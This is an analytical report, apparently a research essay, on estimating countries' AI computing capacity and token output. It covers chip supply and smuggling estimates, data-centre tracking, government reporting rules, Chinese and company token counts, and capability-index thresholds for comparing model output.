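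Component supplies provide a partial check on estimates of chip sales. Every advanced chip needs memory, packaging and a piece of a silicon wafer, so a sales estimate implies a demand for each. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes comparing that demand with what analysts think the industry supplied. If the chips would have needed more memory than factories made, the sales estimate is too high. But the supply figures can be wrong too. In early 2025, Morgan Stanley used packaging allocations to forecast that Amazon would get 1.1–1.4 million Trainium2 chips that year. The current estimate by You et al. is about 2 million.

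Sales records usually name a seller and sometimes a buyer, but not the country where the chips end up. The AI Chip Owners explorer therefore assigns chips to companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. All five are American, so these records are well suited to counting chips by the owner's country. Counting them by location also requires an estimate of how much hardware these companies keep abroad.

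### Approved, shipped and installed

A chip can take months to get from the factory to a working rack. For their AMD figures, You et al. warn that they count chips sold, which customers switch on after an unknown delay. The delay matters more when the stock of chips is growing quickly, because recent purchases then make up a large part of it.

China's purchases of American chips in 2026 are an extreme case. The Commerce Department approved exports of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to licence records that a House of Representatives committee released in November. The records mark these entries "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). They show what Chinese companies were allowed to buy, and perhaps what they wanted, but they don't show any deliveries.

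Other chips have shipped but not reached their destination. Citing Reuters, the blogger Crawford (2026) writes in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in Hong Kong in late 2026. The Chinese government had let some H200s into the mainland but had not approved large-scale imports. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, so the stockpile is equivalent to about 600,000 H100s. Epoch AI's smuggling report implies that all of China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so counting the Hong Kong chips could raise the Chinese total by a large fraction.

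These stockpiled chips should count as zero in a sustained output rate until someone installs them. Trade data won't necessarily show that they are uninstalled. International statistics treat Hong Kong and mainland China as separate customs territories, but many analysts combine the two, which would add the stockpile to China's capacity.

### Satellite images, permits and power

Large data centres are hard to hide, and Epoch AI tracks them in a dataset that draws on satellite images, building and environmental permits, and company statements. As of July 2026, the dataset covered more than 60 very large AI sites, some operating and some under construction, with computing power equal to about 12 million H100s. Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that this was about 27% of the world's deployed AI computing power.

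Images are better evidence of a data centre's power capacity than of its chips. Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and the cooling units that remove it usually stand on the roof or beside the building, where an analyst can count them. If an image shows 100 cooling units that can each remove 2 megawatts of heat, and the operator keeps a fifth of them in reserve, the building can support about 160 megawatts of computing. Permits for backup generators or gas turbines often state their capacity, which gives a second estimate. A series of images also shows when each building was finished.

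Estimating the number of chips from power is less certain. If the chips were as efficient as those at Colossus 2, 160 megawatts would power 160,000 H100-equivalents, but only 51,000 if they were as efficient as those at Google's site in Pryor. Company statements can help to check the estimates. For example, Amazon said that it would have a million Trainium2s online by the end of 2025, which supports Epoch AI's estimate for the Indiana campus. But in January 2026, You and colleagues used an estimate for the Mississippi campus from June 2025, which may have been too low by then.

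Liang's two figures imply a world total of about 44 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's smuggling report puts 660,000 H100-equivalents at roughly 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, which implies a total of about 22 million then. Liang's total looks plausible, because doubling in seven months fits the 3.4-fold annual growth that Epoch AI has estimated for arithmetic capacity. The 27% coverage is less certain, because Liang's 12 million may include hardware that companies have yet to install at unfinished sites.

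Even at 27% coverage, most of the world's AI hardware is elsewhere, in smaller data centres, rented halls inside shared buildings, or large sites that nobody has identified. This is probably a bigger problem for measuring inference than for measuring training, since a company can serve its users from dozens of ordinary sites. Overhead images also don't show whether the chips in a building are training models or serving users.

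Coverage probably varies by country as well. Only three of the 60 or so largest sites are in China, and one that Epoch AI has studied closely, Huawei's in Horinger, has 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2. China may have few giant sites, or its sites may be harder to find because companies there disclose less. We can't tell which from the dataset alone, because sites that nobody has found don't appear in it.

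### Catalogues of clusters and the Top500

In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues catalogued computing clusters instead of buildings. They searched news reports, company announcements and other public sources for clusters with AI chips, and included those with at least 1% of the performance of the largest known cluster at the time. For each of about 500 clusters, they recorded what they could find about its chips, performance, power, cost, owner and location. They estimated that the catalogue covered only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity.

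Low coverage would barely distort comparisons between countries if every country disclosed the same share of its systems. But a catalogue might cover 20% of the capacity in country A and only 5% in country B. If A has 70% of the world's capacity and B has 30%, the catalogue would contain 14% of the world's capacity from A and 1.5% from B, so A's share would appear to be 90%. The catalogue's total coverage would be 15.5%, well within the range that Pilz and colleagues give.

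Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) used Epoch AI's records of clusters up to July 2025 to compare countries. They treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds, because the records include only verified systems and China discloses little, and they left China out of their chart of planned clusters. This seems the right way to use a catalogue, because it can show that a country has at least a certain capacity, but a low figure is weak evidence that the country has no more.

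The Top500 list of supercomputers is even less related to AI output. It relies on voluntary submissions and ranks machines by their speed at 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations need for accuracy. AI models mostly run on 16-bit, 8-bit or 4-bit numbers, and chip designers have begun to sacrifice 64-bit speed for speed at these lower precisions. An H100 can perform 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second and a B300 only about 1.3 trillion, although the B300 is far better at inference. A country that replaced all its H100s with B300s could fall down the list while its AI output rose many times over.

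The list also omits most of the machines that matter for AI output. El Capitan, the American government supercomputer that took first place in November 2024, uses about 44,500 AMD MI300A chips. Amazon's Indiana campus has about a million Trainium2s, equal to about 670,000 H100s in 8-bit arithmetic, but it isn't on the list because it is a commercial cloud site.

### Finding errors by comparing records

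Every international shipment should appear twice in trade statistics, once as an export and once as an import. When the two entries differ widely, at least one is wrong. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Isabel Juniewicz of Epoch AI reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

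Some difference between such records is normal. Importers usually include freight and insurance in the value and exporters don't, but this adds only a few per cent, and the Chinese figure is more than six times the Malaysian one. Trade through a third country could explain a larger gap. If a Malaysian factory sends servers to Singapore and a trader there sells them on to China, Malaysia may record an export to Singapore while China records an import from Malaysia. This can be legal as long as the servers contain no restricted chips.

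Smuggling would produce the same pattern. A smuggler has good reason to lie to Malaysian customs but less reason to lie to the Chinese authorities, because selling the restricted chips isn't illegal in China. In October 2026 Malaysia announced that it had intercepted $12.2 million of servers with AI chips, which the shippers had declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Such a false declaration would remove a shipment from Malaysia's recorded server exports but not from China's recorded server imports. The seizure is tiny compared with the $3.2 billion gap, but it shows that the method exists.

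If the whole gap consisted of servers like those in the Supermicro case, it would be about 180,000 H100-equivalents. This is an upper-end estimate because some of the servers may have been ordinary ones. In *Covert Compute*, a report for the Washington research organisation C4ADS, Kondi (2026) similarly combined Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company ownership records to trace several routes by which Nvidia's restricted chips reach China, including purchases by universities.

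Records for a single company can also conflict. Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips up to November 2025, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at the company's sites. Journalists have reported on the missing 50,000, and Epoch AI counts them among the chips that smugglers may have sent to China. In a larger case, American prosecutors accuse several Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company.

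Epoch AI's smuggling report uses cases like these to estimate how much is smuggled in total. Its database of alleged diversions adds up to 282,000 H100-equivalents, and Supermicro and Megaspeed account for nearly 90% of that. The estimate depends on what share of smuggling is detected, which Epoch AI has to guess. If 200,000 H100-equivalents from known cases really reached China, the total would be 250,000 at a detection rate of 80% and 2 million at a rate of 10%. Epoch AI's central guess is about 25%, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud.

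A second estimate starts from the black market inside China. Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year, then adds an allowance for smuggling that bypasses dealers. The two methods give medians of 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents, and the combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because both ranges are so wide that they would have overlapped even if one median had been twice the other, and some of the same chips appear in the evidence for both.

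The combined median is about a third of all the computing power in China, so this correction matters more for China than most refinements to the customs data, though it hardly matters for the United States. Epoch AI's figure covers only hardware that entered China. Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, which US rules generally permit, and anyone counting capacity by who uses it would have to add those chips from another source.

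### What governments require companies to report

A government could avoid much of this work by asking operators what they have. The European Union comes fairly close to doing so. Under Commission Delegated Regulation 2024/1364, data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment must report to a European database every year. Among other things, operators report how much power the equipment can draw, the electricity used by the equipment and by the whole site, and the water consumed. They also give one figure for server capacity and one for storage.

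An analyst could work out a site's average load from the first two items. A data centre with 100 megawatts of equipment that used 500 gigawatt-hours in a year drew an average of 57 megawatts. But the rules omit the most important item for estimating an AI output rate, because the server figure doesn't separate AI chips from other processors or list them by type. The database also keeps figures for individual sites confidential and publishes only aggregates. The regulation is better suited to its purpose, which is energy efficiency.

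The United States briefly planned to collect this data more directly. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI told the Commerce Department to make companies report the location and total computing power of any very large computing cluster they owned or were acquiring. The threshold was 10²⁰ operations per second, about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit speed. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished a permanent rule. The reports would have given good data on the largest sites but none on the many smaller ones that serve users.

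Five companies hold 71% of the world's AI computing power. If a rule required just these five to report their chips by type and country, most of the chip row in the table would no longer depend on estimates, at least outside China. The companies would probably object that the figures reveal their plans to competitors. Publishing national totals after a delay would reduce that problem but not remove it, because one company may own nearly all the chips in a small country.

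Some data that governments collect for other purposes is also useful. Taiwan requires every listed company to publish its monthly sales by the 10th of the following month. Culpium's *Tracking the AI Compute Rollout With Taiwan Monthly Data* calls these figures the best leading indicator of demand. Since Taiwanese firms package the chips and assemble many of the servers, their sales show changes in AI hardware production within weeks, but not where the hardware goes. Since 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to ship AI chips of American origin out of the country, but the rule doesn't cover chips that operators run there.

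Export-control officials are also interested in records from the chips themselves. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the controls, now relies on trade and licence data, intelligence, tips and inspections abroad. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), says in an interview in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) that a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and that smugglers can step in at each sale. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require companies to verify where chips are.

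Feldgoise and two colleagues favour measuring how long a signal takes to travel from a chip to a trusted server and back. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Signals in real networks travel more slowly than light in a vacuum, so the chip is usually much closer than that. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than this method, although Feldgoise says it has serious limitations.

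Such checks could eventually count exported chips by location, with far less guesswork than customs values require. They would miss Huawei's chips and older hardware that can't respond to the signal. They also wouldn't show how heavily a chip is used once installed, which only the companies running it know.

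## Counts of tokens served

Some companies that run AI chips publish how many tokens their models process, and China has a national figure. These counts measure production rather than capacity. They come from real traffic, so nobody has to guess how many chips are working, how good the software is or which model is running. However, it is hard to find out what each count includes.

### China's national figure

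In March 2026 Liu Liehong, head of China's National Data Administration, told a government press conference that the country was using more than 140 trillion tokens a day. *我国日均词元调用量超过140万亿* (陈, 2026) also reports Liu's earlier figures of 100 billion a day in early 2024 and 100 trillion at the end of 2025.

The figure for June 2026 is much harder to trace. On 27 August the state broadcaster's finance channel, CCTV Finance, reported that daily use had passed 500 trillion tokens by June. 证券时报's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿* repeats the report but doesn't define the figure or name the body that issued it. The Communist Party's main newspaper printed the figure in September alongside an industry ministry plan for software, also without naming an issuer (人民日报's *截至今年6月，中国日均词元调用量已突破五百万亿* (2026)). Tang Daosheng, a Tencent executive, gave the same figure for July, according to EconoTimes' *Tencent Executive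 Links China’s 500 Trillion Daily Token Calls to AI Growth* (2026). CCTV Finance was still using it in mid-November.

The official term translates as "token calls". The closest thing to a definition is in TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026), which describes the June figure as aggregate processing by models rather than a number of users or models. It does not specify whether the figure includes input, companies' use of their own models, or customers abroad. Liu said in November that the agency still had to improve the standards for metering and billing tokens, according to 每经网's *国家数据局：积极拓展词元服务应用场景* (2026).

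China has a legal way to collect such data. The agency runs a yearly survey of data resources, with the approval of the National Bureau of Statistics. *全国数据资源统计调查制度* (国家数据局, 2025) quotes the Statistics Law, which requires respondents to report truthfully and bars officials from revealing information that identifies them. The agency could therefore add up companies' confidential figures and publish only the total. But the survey covers a sample of companies, and 邱's (2026) summary of the 2025 results doesn't explain how the agency derives a national token count from that sample.

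The survey's total for 2025 is hard to reconcile with its daily rates. 刘 and 刘 (2026), in *指数级增长 2025年我国词元调用量约21100万亿*, report that daily use grew exponentially during 2025, from over 1 trillion tokens to 100 trillion, and totaled about 21,100 trillion for the year. Steady exponential growth from 1 trillion to 100 trillion would give a total of only about 7,800 trillion, and even linear growth would give only 18,400 trillion. To reach 21,100 trillion, use would have had to rise quickly early in the year and then slow down, which doesn't fit exponential growth. It seems more likely that the total and the daily rates cover somewhat different things. The market research firm 艾媒咨询, in *2026年中国词元经济产业链全景分析报告* (2026), puts the 2025 total at 24,619 trillion, 17% above the official figure.

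### The jump in the second quarter

Daily use rose 40% between December and March, and 3.6-fold between March and June. None of the reports indicates whether the scope of the count changed over this period.

There are some reasons to suspect that it did. The agency's head gave the March figure in public, while the June figure has no named source. Officials and state media were also slow to adopt the June figure. TechNode's *China’s daily AI token calls reach 140 trillion* (2026) reports that the deputy head of a state research academy still cited the March figure of 140 trillion in a television preview published on 18 July. Xinhua's *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026) also cited it on 3 August.

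Chinese statistics on AI computing power differ greatly depending on which body compiles them. The agency's survey for 2024, *全国数据资源调查报告（2024年）*, put the country's total at 90 exaFLOP/s (an exaFLOP/s is 10¹⁸ operations per second). The industry ministry's figure for June 2026 is 2,185 exaFLOP/s, up 177% in a year, which implies about 790 in June 2025. China can't have multiplied its AI hardware almost ninefold in half a year, so the two bodies must be counting different facilities or rating chips differently. The March and June token figures could be inconsistent in a similar way if they came from different bodies.

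Some Chinese companies did grow at this pace. The AI developer MiniMax processed 20 times as many tokens in July as in January, according to 虎嗅's *Token正在成为AI经济学的新尺度，但我们还不会统计它* (2026), a commentary by the research group Weijin. That is about 65% a month, above the 53% that the national figures require. TechNode reports that Tencent's Hunyuan 3 had 68 times as many token calls in its first week as its predecessor. But these are favourable cases, because one company or new model can grow 20-fold more easily than a whole country, whose total includes older services that grow slowly.

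Real growth probably explains a good part of the jump, since agents had begun to spread and use far more tokens than chat. Still, until someone publishes a definition, it is safer to treat the June figure as the start of a new series than to calculate a growth rate from March.

### The world total and the company totals

The table converts the main counts to tokens per second. The figures for ByteDance and OpenAI come from 虎嗅, which collected them from company statements. Those for Meta and the world come from Epoch AI, which cites an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View for the world figure.

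| Count | As published | Billion tokens per second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China, December 2025 | 100 trillion a day | 1.2 |
| China, March 2026 | 140 trillion a day | 1.6 |
| China, June 2026 | 500 trillion a day | 5.8 |
| World | 40 quadrillion a quarter | 5.1 |
| ByteDance | 180 trillion a day | 2.1 |
| Google, all products | 3.2 quadrillion a month | 1.2 |
| Google, API, second quarter of 2026 | 22 billion a minute | 0.37 |
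| OpenAI, API, April 2026 | 15 billion a minute | 0.25 |
| Meta's employees | 60 trillion a month | 0.02 |

China's June figure is larger than the estimate for the whole world, but the two figures are for different times. Epoch AI cited the world estimate in May 2026, so the quarter it covers probably ended in March or earlier. Epoch AI also says that token counts have been growing about tenfold a year. At that rate, the world estimate of 5.1 billion would grow to about 11 billion in four months, and China would account for roughly half of the world's tokens.

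That isn't impossible, but the March figure fits much more easily. At 1.6 billion tokens per second, China would have had about a third of the world total, with Google at about a quarter. The conflict therefore comes almost entirely from the second-quarter jump. If the June figure includes kinds of use that Exponential View left out, both numbers can be right without being comparable.

ByteDance's count of 180 trillion tokens a day exceeds the national total for March and is 36% of the total for June. 虎嗅 doubts that the remaining 64% is enough to cover all the other companies. Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent, Baidu and the telecoms operators all run large clouds, and developers such as DeepSeek and Zhipu are building their own computing centres. ByteDance may really have that large a share, or its count may cover more than the national one does.

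### Broad and narrow counts

A company's token count can depend heavily on which of its services are included. At its I/O conference, Google said that its API, through which other companies' software sends requests to its models, was processing about 19 billion tokens a minute, or 28 trillion a day. It also said that all its products together processed 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, or 107 trillion a day, almost four times as many.

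Much of the difference presumably comes from products such as search, where Google writes an AI summary above the results even if the user didn't ask for one. A company can raise its count sharply by adding an AI feature to a product people already use. Google's monthly total rose 330-fold in two years, from 9.7 trillion to 3.2 quadrillion tokens (Jing, 2026, *Zettabyte urges new standard for quality AI compute as demand surges*). The number of people who wanted AI output surely grew much less.

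虎嗅 suggests that ByteDance's 180 trillion is a broad count, in which case it should be compared with Google's 107 trillion, not Google's 28 trillion or OpenAI's 22 trillion. A broad count seems likely because ByteDance runs Doubao, a very popular chatbot. The national figure may be broad too. OpenAI's figure covers only the API and leaves out ChatGPT, so comparing it with ByteDance's would greatly understate American production.

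Companies may also differ in whether they count internal use. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or about 2 trillion a day. This is much less than Google's traffic, but more than the official count for all of China at the start of 2025. Those tokens belong in a measure of national output because producing them used real hardware for real work, but a count based on API sales would miss them.

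### Input, cached input and output

An even larger difference comes from the kinds of token a company counts. If 96% of the input comes from a cache, a provider could report the median request in SemiAnalysis' Claude Code sessions in three ways:

| What the provider counts | Tokens |
| --- | --- |
| All input and output | about 142,500 |
| New input and output | about 6,100 |
| Output only | 444 |

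The largest count is more than 300 times the smallest for the same work. Headline counts probably use the most inclusive method, since companies usually charge for cached input too, at a lower price, and have reason to publish a big number. By that method, 500 trillion tokens a day would be 3.5 billion requests of this size, or two to three for each person in China. Few people there run coding agents all day, but automated programs can send many requests without anyone typing.

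If the counts for China and the world do include all input, the output in them is far smaller. It depends on the ratio of input to output, which neither source gives:

| Input tokens per output token | Output tokens per second, China in June 2026 | Output tokens per second, world estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 640 million | 570 million |
| 25 | 220 million | 200 million |
| 128 | 45 million | 39 million |

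A shift from chat to agents can raise a country's token count many times over while the amount of text its models write barely changes. Some of the growth in China's count in 2026 may come from such a shift. TechNode mentions agents that repeatedly retrieve information, read context, call tools and process the results.

### Resale and borders

The same token can also enter a total more than once. Suppose a programmer sends a 10,000-token request through OpenRouter, which forwards it to a model developer, which runs it on chips rented from a cloud company. If all three companies report those tokens, the total is 30,000. Liu described this kind of supply chain in August, with firms that lease computing power, make models, or provide data or technical services (钛媒体's *国家数据局：词元市场需求呈现爆发式增长* (2026)). A statistician could avoid the problem by counting tokens only where the model runs. Neither the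 Chinese figures nor the account of Exponential View's estimate shows whether anyone did so.

Traffic on one platform cannot measure a country's total output. Xinhua writes that Chinese models had led the world in weekly tokens for 13 consecutive weeks, but the data are from OpenRouter alone. 虎嗅's figures for a test in August imply that OpenRouter handled about 115 trillion tokens in just under a week, or roughly 200 million a second. That is about 4% of Exponential View's estimate for the world. Big companies usually buy directly from developers, and those purchases don't appear in OpenRouter's data.

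OpenRouter's ranking also assigns tokens to the country that developed the model. An American company might run an open Chinese model on chips in Virginia for a customer in Brazil. Those tokens would count as Chinese in the ranking, American in a count by location or ownership of the hardware, and Brazilian in a count by use. 虎嗅 expects such cases to become more common as Kimi's developer and others seek to sell through Amazon's cloud and share the revenue. It isn't clear which rule China's national figure follows. If it includes Chinese models running abroad, part of the 500 trillion was generated on computers outside China.

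### Why production is not capacity

虎嗅 ends with the puzzle that China seems to use more tokens a day than the United States despite having much less computing power. A rough calculation shows that the count is at least physically possible. If all 5.8 billion tokens per second went through Kimi K2.6, which needs 64 billion operations per token excluding attention, processing them would take about 370 exaFLOP/s, or 17% of the industry ministry's figure of 2,185 exaFLOP/s. The true share could be far lower, because cached input takes almost no new arithmetic and many requests go to smaller models. A country can lead in tokens served by using a larger share of its hardware for high-volume requests that each need little compute.

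A count of tokens served is only a lower bound on capacity, and it applies only to the models, requests and speeds that users chose.

Daily averages don't show the capacity that sits unused outside peak hours. If traffic in the busiest hour were twice the average, China's chips would have to handle 11.6 billion tokens per second in that hour to serve 500 trillion a day.

Dividing the number of tokens served by a utilisation rate doesn't give a reliable estimate of capacity. The ministry put the utilisation of China's computing facilities at 71.4% in June 2026, and dividing 500 trillion tokens a day by 0.714 gives 700 trillion. But the 71.4% covers all computing facilities, including those that don't run AI models, and some of the busy ones are training models. A chip can also be busy and still produce few tokens if it serves only a few users at a time.

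Shortages can hold production down even when users want more. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic has cut quotas during peak hours and encouraged customers to use its models at other times. Production during peak hours may be close to capacity, and it is a poor measure of demand. In China, 第一财经's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿* (2026) describes a shortage of AI computing that new chips cannot relieve in the short term, so operators are trying to get more out of the hardware they have. The inference system Mooncake assigns prefill and decode to separate groups of chips and can handle 75% more requests on the same hardware. A gain like this raises capacity, but a token count could rise by the same amount because of new chips or fuller use of old ones.

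Price also affects production. An architect at MiniMax said that falling prices had sped up the growth in use, and that the company charged 2.1 yuan per million input tokens and 8.4 yuan per million output tokens, less than a tenth of the price of some foreign models (第一财经's *部分国产大模型调用量暴涨6800%* (2026)). When a company with idle chips cuts its prices, production rises but capacity stays the same.

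Revenue per token suggests how different the markets may be, though the available figures exaggerate the difference. 虎嗅 puts the annualised revenue of ByteDance's model business at about $4 billion and OpenAI's at more than $40 billion. Dividing by the token counts gives about 6 cents per million tokens for ByteDance and $5 for OpenAI. But OpenAI's revenue includes ChatGPT subscriptions, while its token count excludes the tokens those subscribers use, and ByteDance's count probably includes a lot of free use. Some of the remaining gap may reflect better or faster models, since token counts don't measure quality or speed.

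Exponential View estimates the world's traffic at 5 billion tokens per second. Based on its own estimates of what GB200 and GB300 chips could produce, Epoch AI concludes that these chips could serve all of it with a model like Kimi K2.6, at least for short and medium requests. If the 5 billion includes input, this comparison understates the spare capacity, because Epoch AI's capacity figures count only output. Assuming the same ratio of input to output for both traffic and capacity, the world's traffic would take up about 3% of the calculated capacity for short and medium requests and 8% for long ones.

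Such low percentages are hard to reconcile with reports of shortages. The real share must be higher, because the calculation assumes that every chip serves users and that racks perform about four times as well as SemiAnalysis' closest measurement. If half the racks served users and performed as measured, 3% would become roughly 25%. Accounting for peak hours, larger models and faster service would raise the share further, but including the 60% of the world's computing power outside these racks would lower it. Exponential View may also have missed a lot of traffic. A large gap remains, and the public numbers aren't good enough to determine which of these factors explains it.

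### The test of GLM-5.3-Flash

In August 2026 the Chinese developer Zhipu provided a rare figure for capacity itself. Before releasing GLM-5.3-Flash, it let people try the model through OpenRouter and OpenCode, a coding tool. 虎嗅 reports that OpenRouter's users put more than 23 trillion tokens through it in less than a week, a fifth of the platform's traffic in that time. OpenCode said the test had an inference capacity of 100 trillion tokens a day. According to Zhipu, clusters of Chinese chips handled all the test requests on both platforms.

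The capacity on offer, 1.2 billion tokens per second, equals the whole country's official count at the end of 2025 and a fifth of the count for June 2026. The figure matters because the independent benchmarks don't cover chips such as Huawei's Ascend. If it is right, one company could serve a recent model on Chinese hardware at a very large scale.

虎嗅 goes too far when it takes the test as showing that Zhipu's cluster can support 100 trillion tokens a day. The traffic it reports, 23 trillion tokens in a week, averages 3.3 trillion a day, or about 3% of the stated capacity. OpenCode's users would have added to that, but 虎嗅 gives no figure for them. The 100 trillion is a statement about what the hardware could do, rather than a record of production like the 3.3 trillion.

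Even if it can, the figure leaves out most of what a measure of sustained output needs, including a speed floor and a workload profile. With 8 input tokens for each output token, 100 trillion tokens a day would include about 130 million output tokens per second. At the median Claude Code request's ratio of 320 to 1, it would include fewer than 4 million. Zhipu may also have borrowed chips from its other services for a few days, which would make the figure a peak rather than a sustainable rate.

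The number of chips would be the most useful addition, because an analyst could then work out each chip's tokens per second and compare that with tests of Nvidia's hardware. 虎嗅 says only that Zhipu's engineers used extra arithmetic to make up for limited bandwidth and extra communication to make up for limited memory. This suggests the cluster's performance depended heavily on software for this one model, and other models might perform much worse on the same chips.

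### Estimates of demand

Epoch AI also estimated how many tokens people would want at current prices, using software engineers as its main example. It started with about 30 million engineers worldwide and a survey in which 47% of developers used AI every day, which gives about 14 million daily users. It then assumed that all of them used AI as heavily as staff at two large technology companies.

Meta gives the lower figure. Its 60 trillion tokens a month come to about 24 million a day for each employee. Epoch AI assumes 25 input tokens for each output token, so about 1 million of these are output. The higher figure comes from reports that Apple lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens. At Kimi K2.6's prices, with most of the input coming from a cache, that buys 25 million output tokens. Multiplying by the number of daily users gives:

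| Basis | Output tokens per user per day | Output tokens per second, all daily users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta's reported use | 1 million | 160 million |
| Apple's reported limit, Claude Opus 4.7 | 5 million | 820 million |
| Apple's reported limit, Kimi K2.6 | 25 million | 4.1 billion |

Epoch AI rounds the range to between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. Comparing this with the published counts requires adding input tokens. At 25 input tokens for each output token, the range becomes 5.2 billion to 104 billion tokens per second. The low end almost exactly matches Exponential View's estimate for all the world's traffic. This is partly a coincidence, because Exponential View's estimate covers search, chat and everything else, while Epoch AI's covers only software engineers.

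The high end is an implausible estimate of demand in 2026. At $300 a day, 14 million people would spend about $1.5 trillion a year, roughly 15 times the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic that 虎嗅 reports for July. The $300 is also a limit for some engineers at one of the world's richest companies, not what a typical engineer there spends. Meta's figure is better evidence because it measures actual use, but Meta can also afford far more than most companies.

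The range affects when Epoch AI's forecast "compute crunch" would arrive, with demand outgrowing the capacity to serve large models. Epoch AI expects demand to grow about tenfold a year and supply to grow 3.4-fold. It put capacity at 6 billion output tokens per second for requests with 25,000 tokens of input. Demand would overtake supply in less than five months if it starts at 4 billion tokens per second, or in about three years if it starts at 200 million. Both estimates assume that token counts track demand for a model of fixed size, but the counts mix small models with large ones, and Epoch AI doesn't know which kind has driven the growth.

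## Comparing output of different quality and in different years

Token counts that mix small models with large ones are hard to compare between countries or years. Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, also differ between developers. If a country switched from a tokenizer that splits a document into 1,000 tokens to one that splits it into 1,300, its output would appear to rise by 30% even if its models produced the same text. An analyst can correct for this difference fairly easily by running sample texts through both tokenizers and converting the counts.

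The number of tokens a model needs for a task varies much more. Epoch AI gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini, set to think at length before answering, used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December GPT-5.2, set to think briefly, reached the same score with about 5 million. At equal token rates, a country running GPT-5.2 would have reached that score nearly nine times as fast as one running o4-mini. If a model can't solve a problem at all, producing more tokens doesn't help.

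An analyst can adjust for quality by assuming every chip runs the same model, by counting only tokens from models above some level of ability, by counting completed tasks, or by weighting tokens by price.

### A fixed reference model

Epoch AI took this approach when it assumed that every chip ran Kimi K2.6. This is a good way to compare hardware, and it suits open models, which anyone with enough chips can run. But it doesn't account for a country having better models. If a developer trains a model that does the same work with half the tokens, useful output doubles but the measure stays the same.

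The choice of reference model can also favour one country's chips. By NVIDIA's figures, the GB300's lead over the H200 is about five times as large with Kimi K3 as with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The measured gap between a country with only GB300s and one with only H200s could therefore change about fivefold depending on which model is used.

### A threshold on a capability scale

Counting only the output of models above a certain level of ability requires a scale that covers many models. A single benchmark isn't enough, because most benchmarks saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) therefore combines scores from 41 benchmarks.

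The index treats each model as having one general level of capability, and each benchmark as having a difficulty and a slope. In simplified form, the expected score follows a logistic curve:

> Expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 150 would score 50%, a model at 160 would score 73% and a model at 190 would score 98%. When scores are close to 100%, a large gain in capability hardly changes them, so Epoch AI has to keep adding harder benchmarks.

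Epoch AI estimates the difficulty of each benchmark from models' scores, fitting all the data jointly. If an old model has taken only an easy test and a new model only a hard one, they can still be placed on the same scale using a third model that took both. If the third model scored 90% on the easy test and 20% on the hard one, its results show how much harder the second test is. Epoch AI then scales the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. A model needs at least four benchmark results to get a score. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the record in November 2026 was 174, for Claude Fable 5.2.

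Epoch AI intends a 10-point gain to mean the same thing anywhere on the scale. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that modelling assumptions determine the size of these intervals, as they do for IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 may not be the same increase in ability as the step from 115 to 130.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, tested how much this matters on a similar scale, fitted to 4,605 benchmark scores. Some of the benchmarks that tie older models to newer ones may have leaked into training data, which would inflate the newer models' scores. Zhu could test nine of these benchmarks for leakage and flagged six. Removing those six left the models in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.998. But it sharply reduced the estimated fall in AI prices under two of Zhu's three statistical methods, because that estimate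 depends on the distances between models on the scale.

This is encouraging for thresholds, which depend much more on the order of the models than on the distances between their scores. Their main weakness is that a small change in a model's score or in the threshold can greatly change a country's measured output. If a country produces 300 million tokens per second from a model that scores 149 and 50 million from one that scores 151, its output is 50 million with a threshold of 150 and 350 million with a threshold of 148. Since scores are uncertain by at least a point or two, it seems wise to report results for several thresholds.

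Developers can also tune their models to do well on particular benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open models do this more aggressively. If so, some open models would pass a threshold despite being weaker than their scores suggest.

### Completed tasks instead of tokens

Counting tasks gets closer to what users want:

> Tasks per second = output tokens per second × success rate ÷ output tokens per attempt

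Suppose country A runs o4-mini and produces 400 million output tokens per second, while country B runs GPT-5.2 and produces 100 million. Both models get about 27% on FrontierMath, so the success rates cancel out and the token counts decide the comparison:

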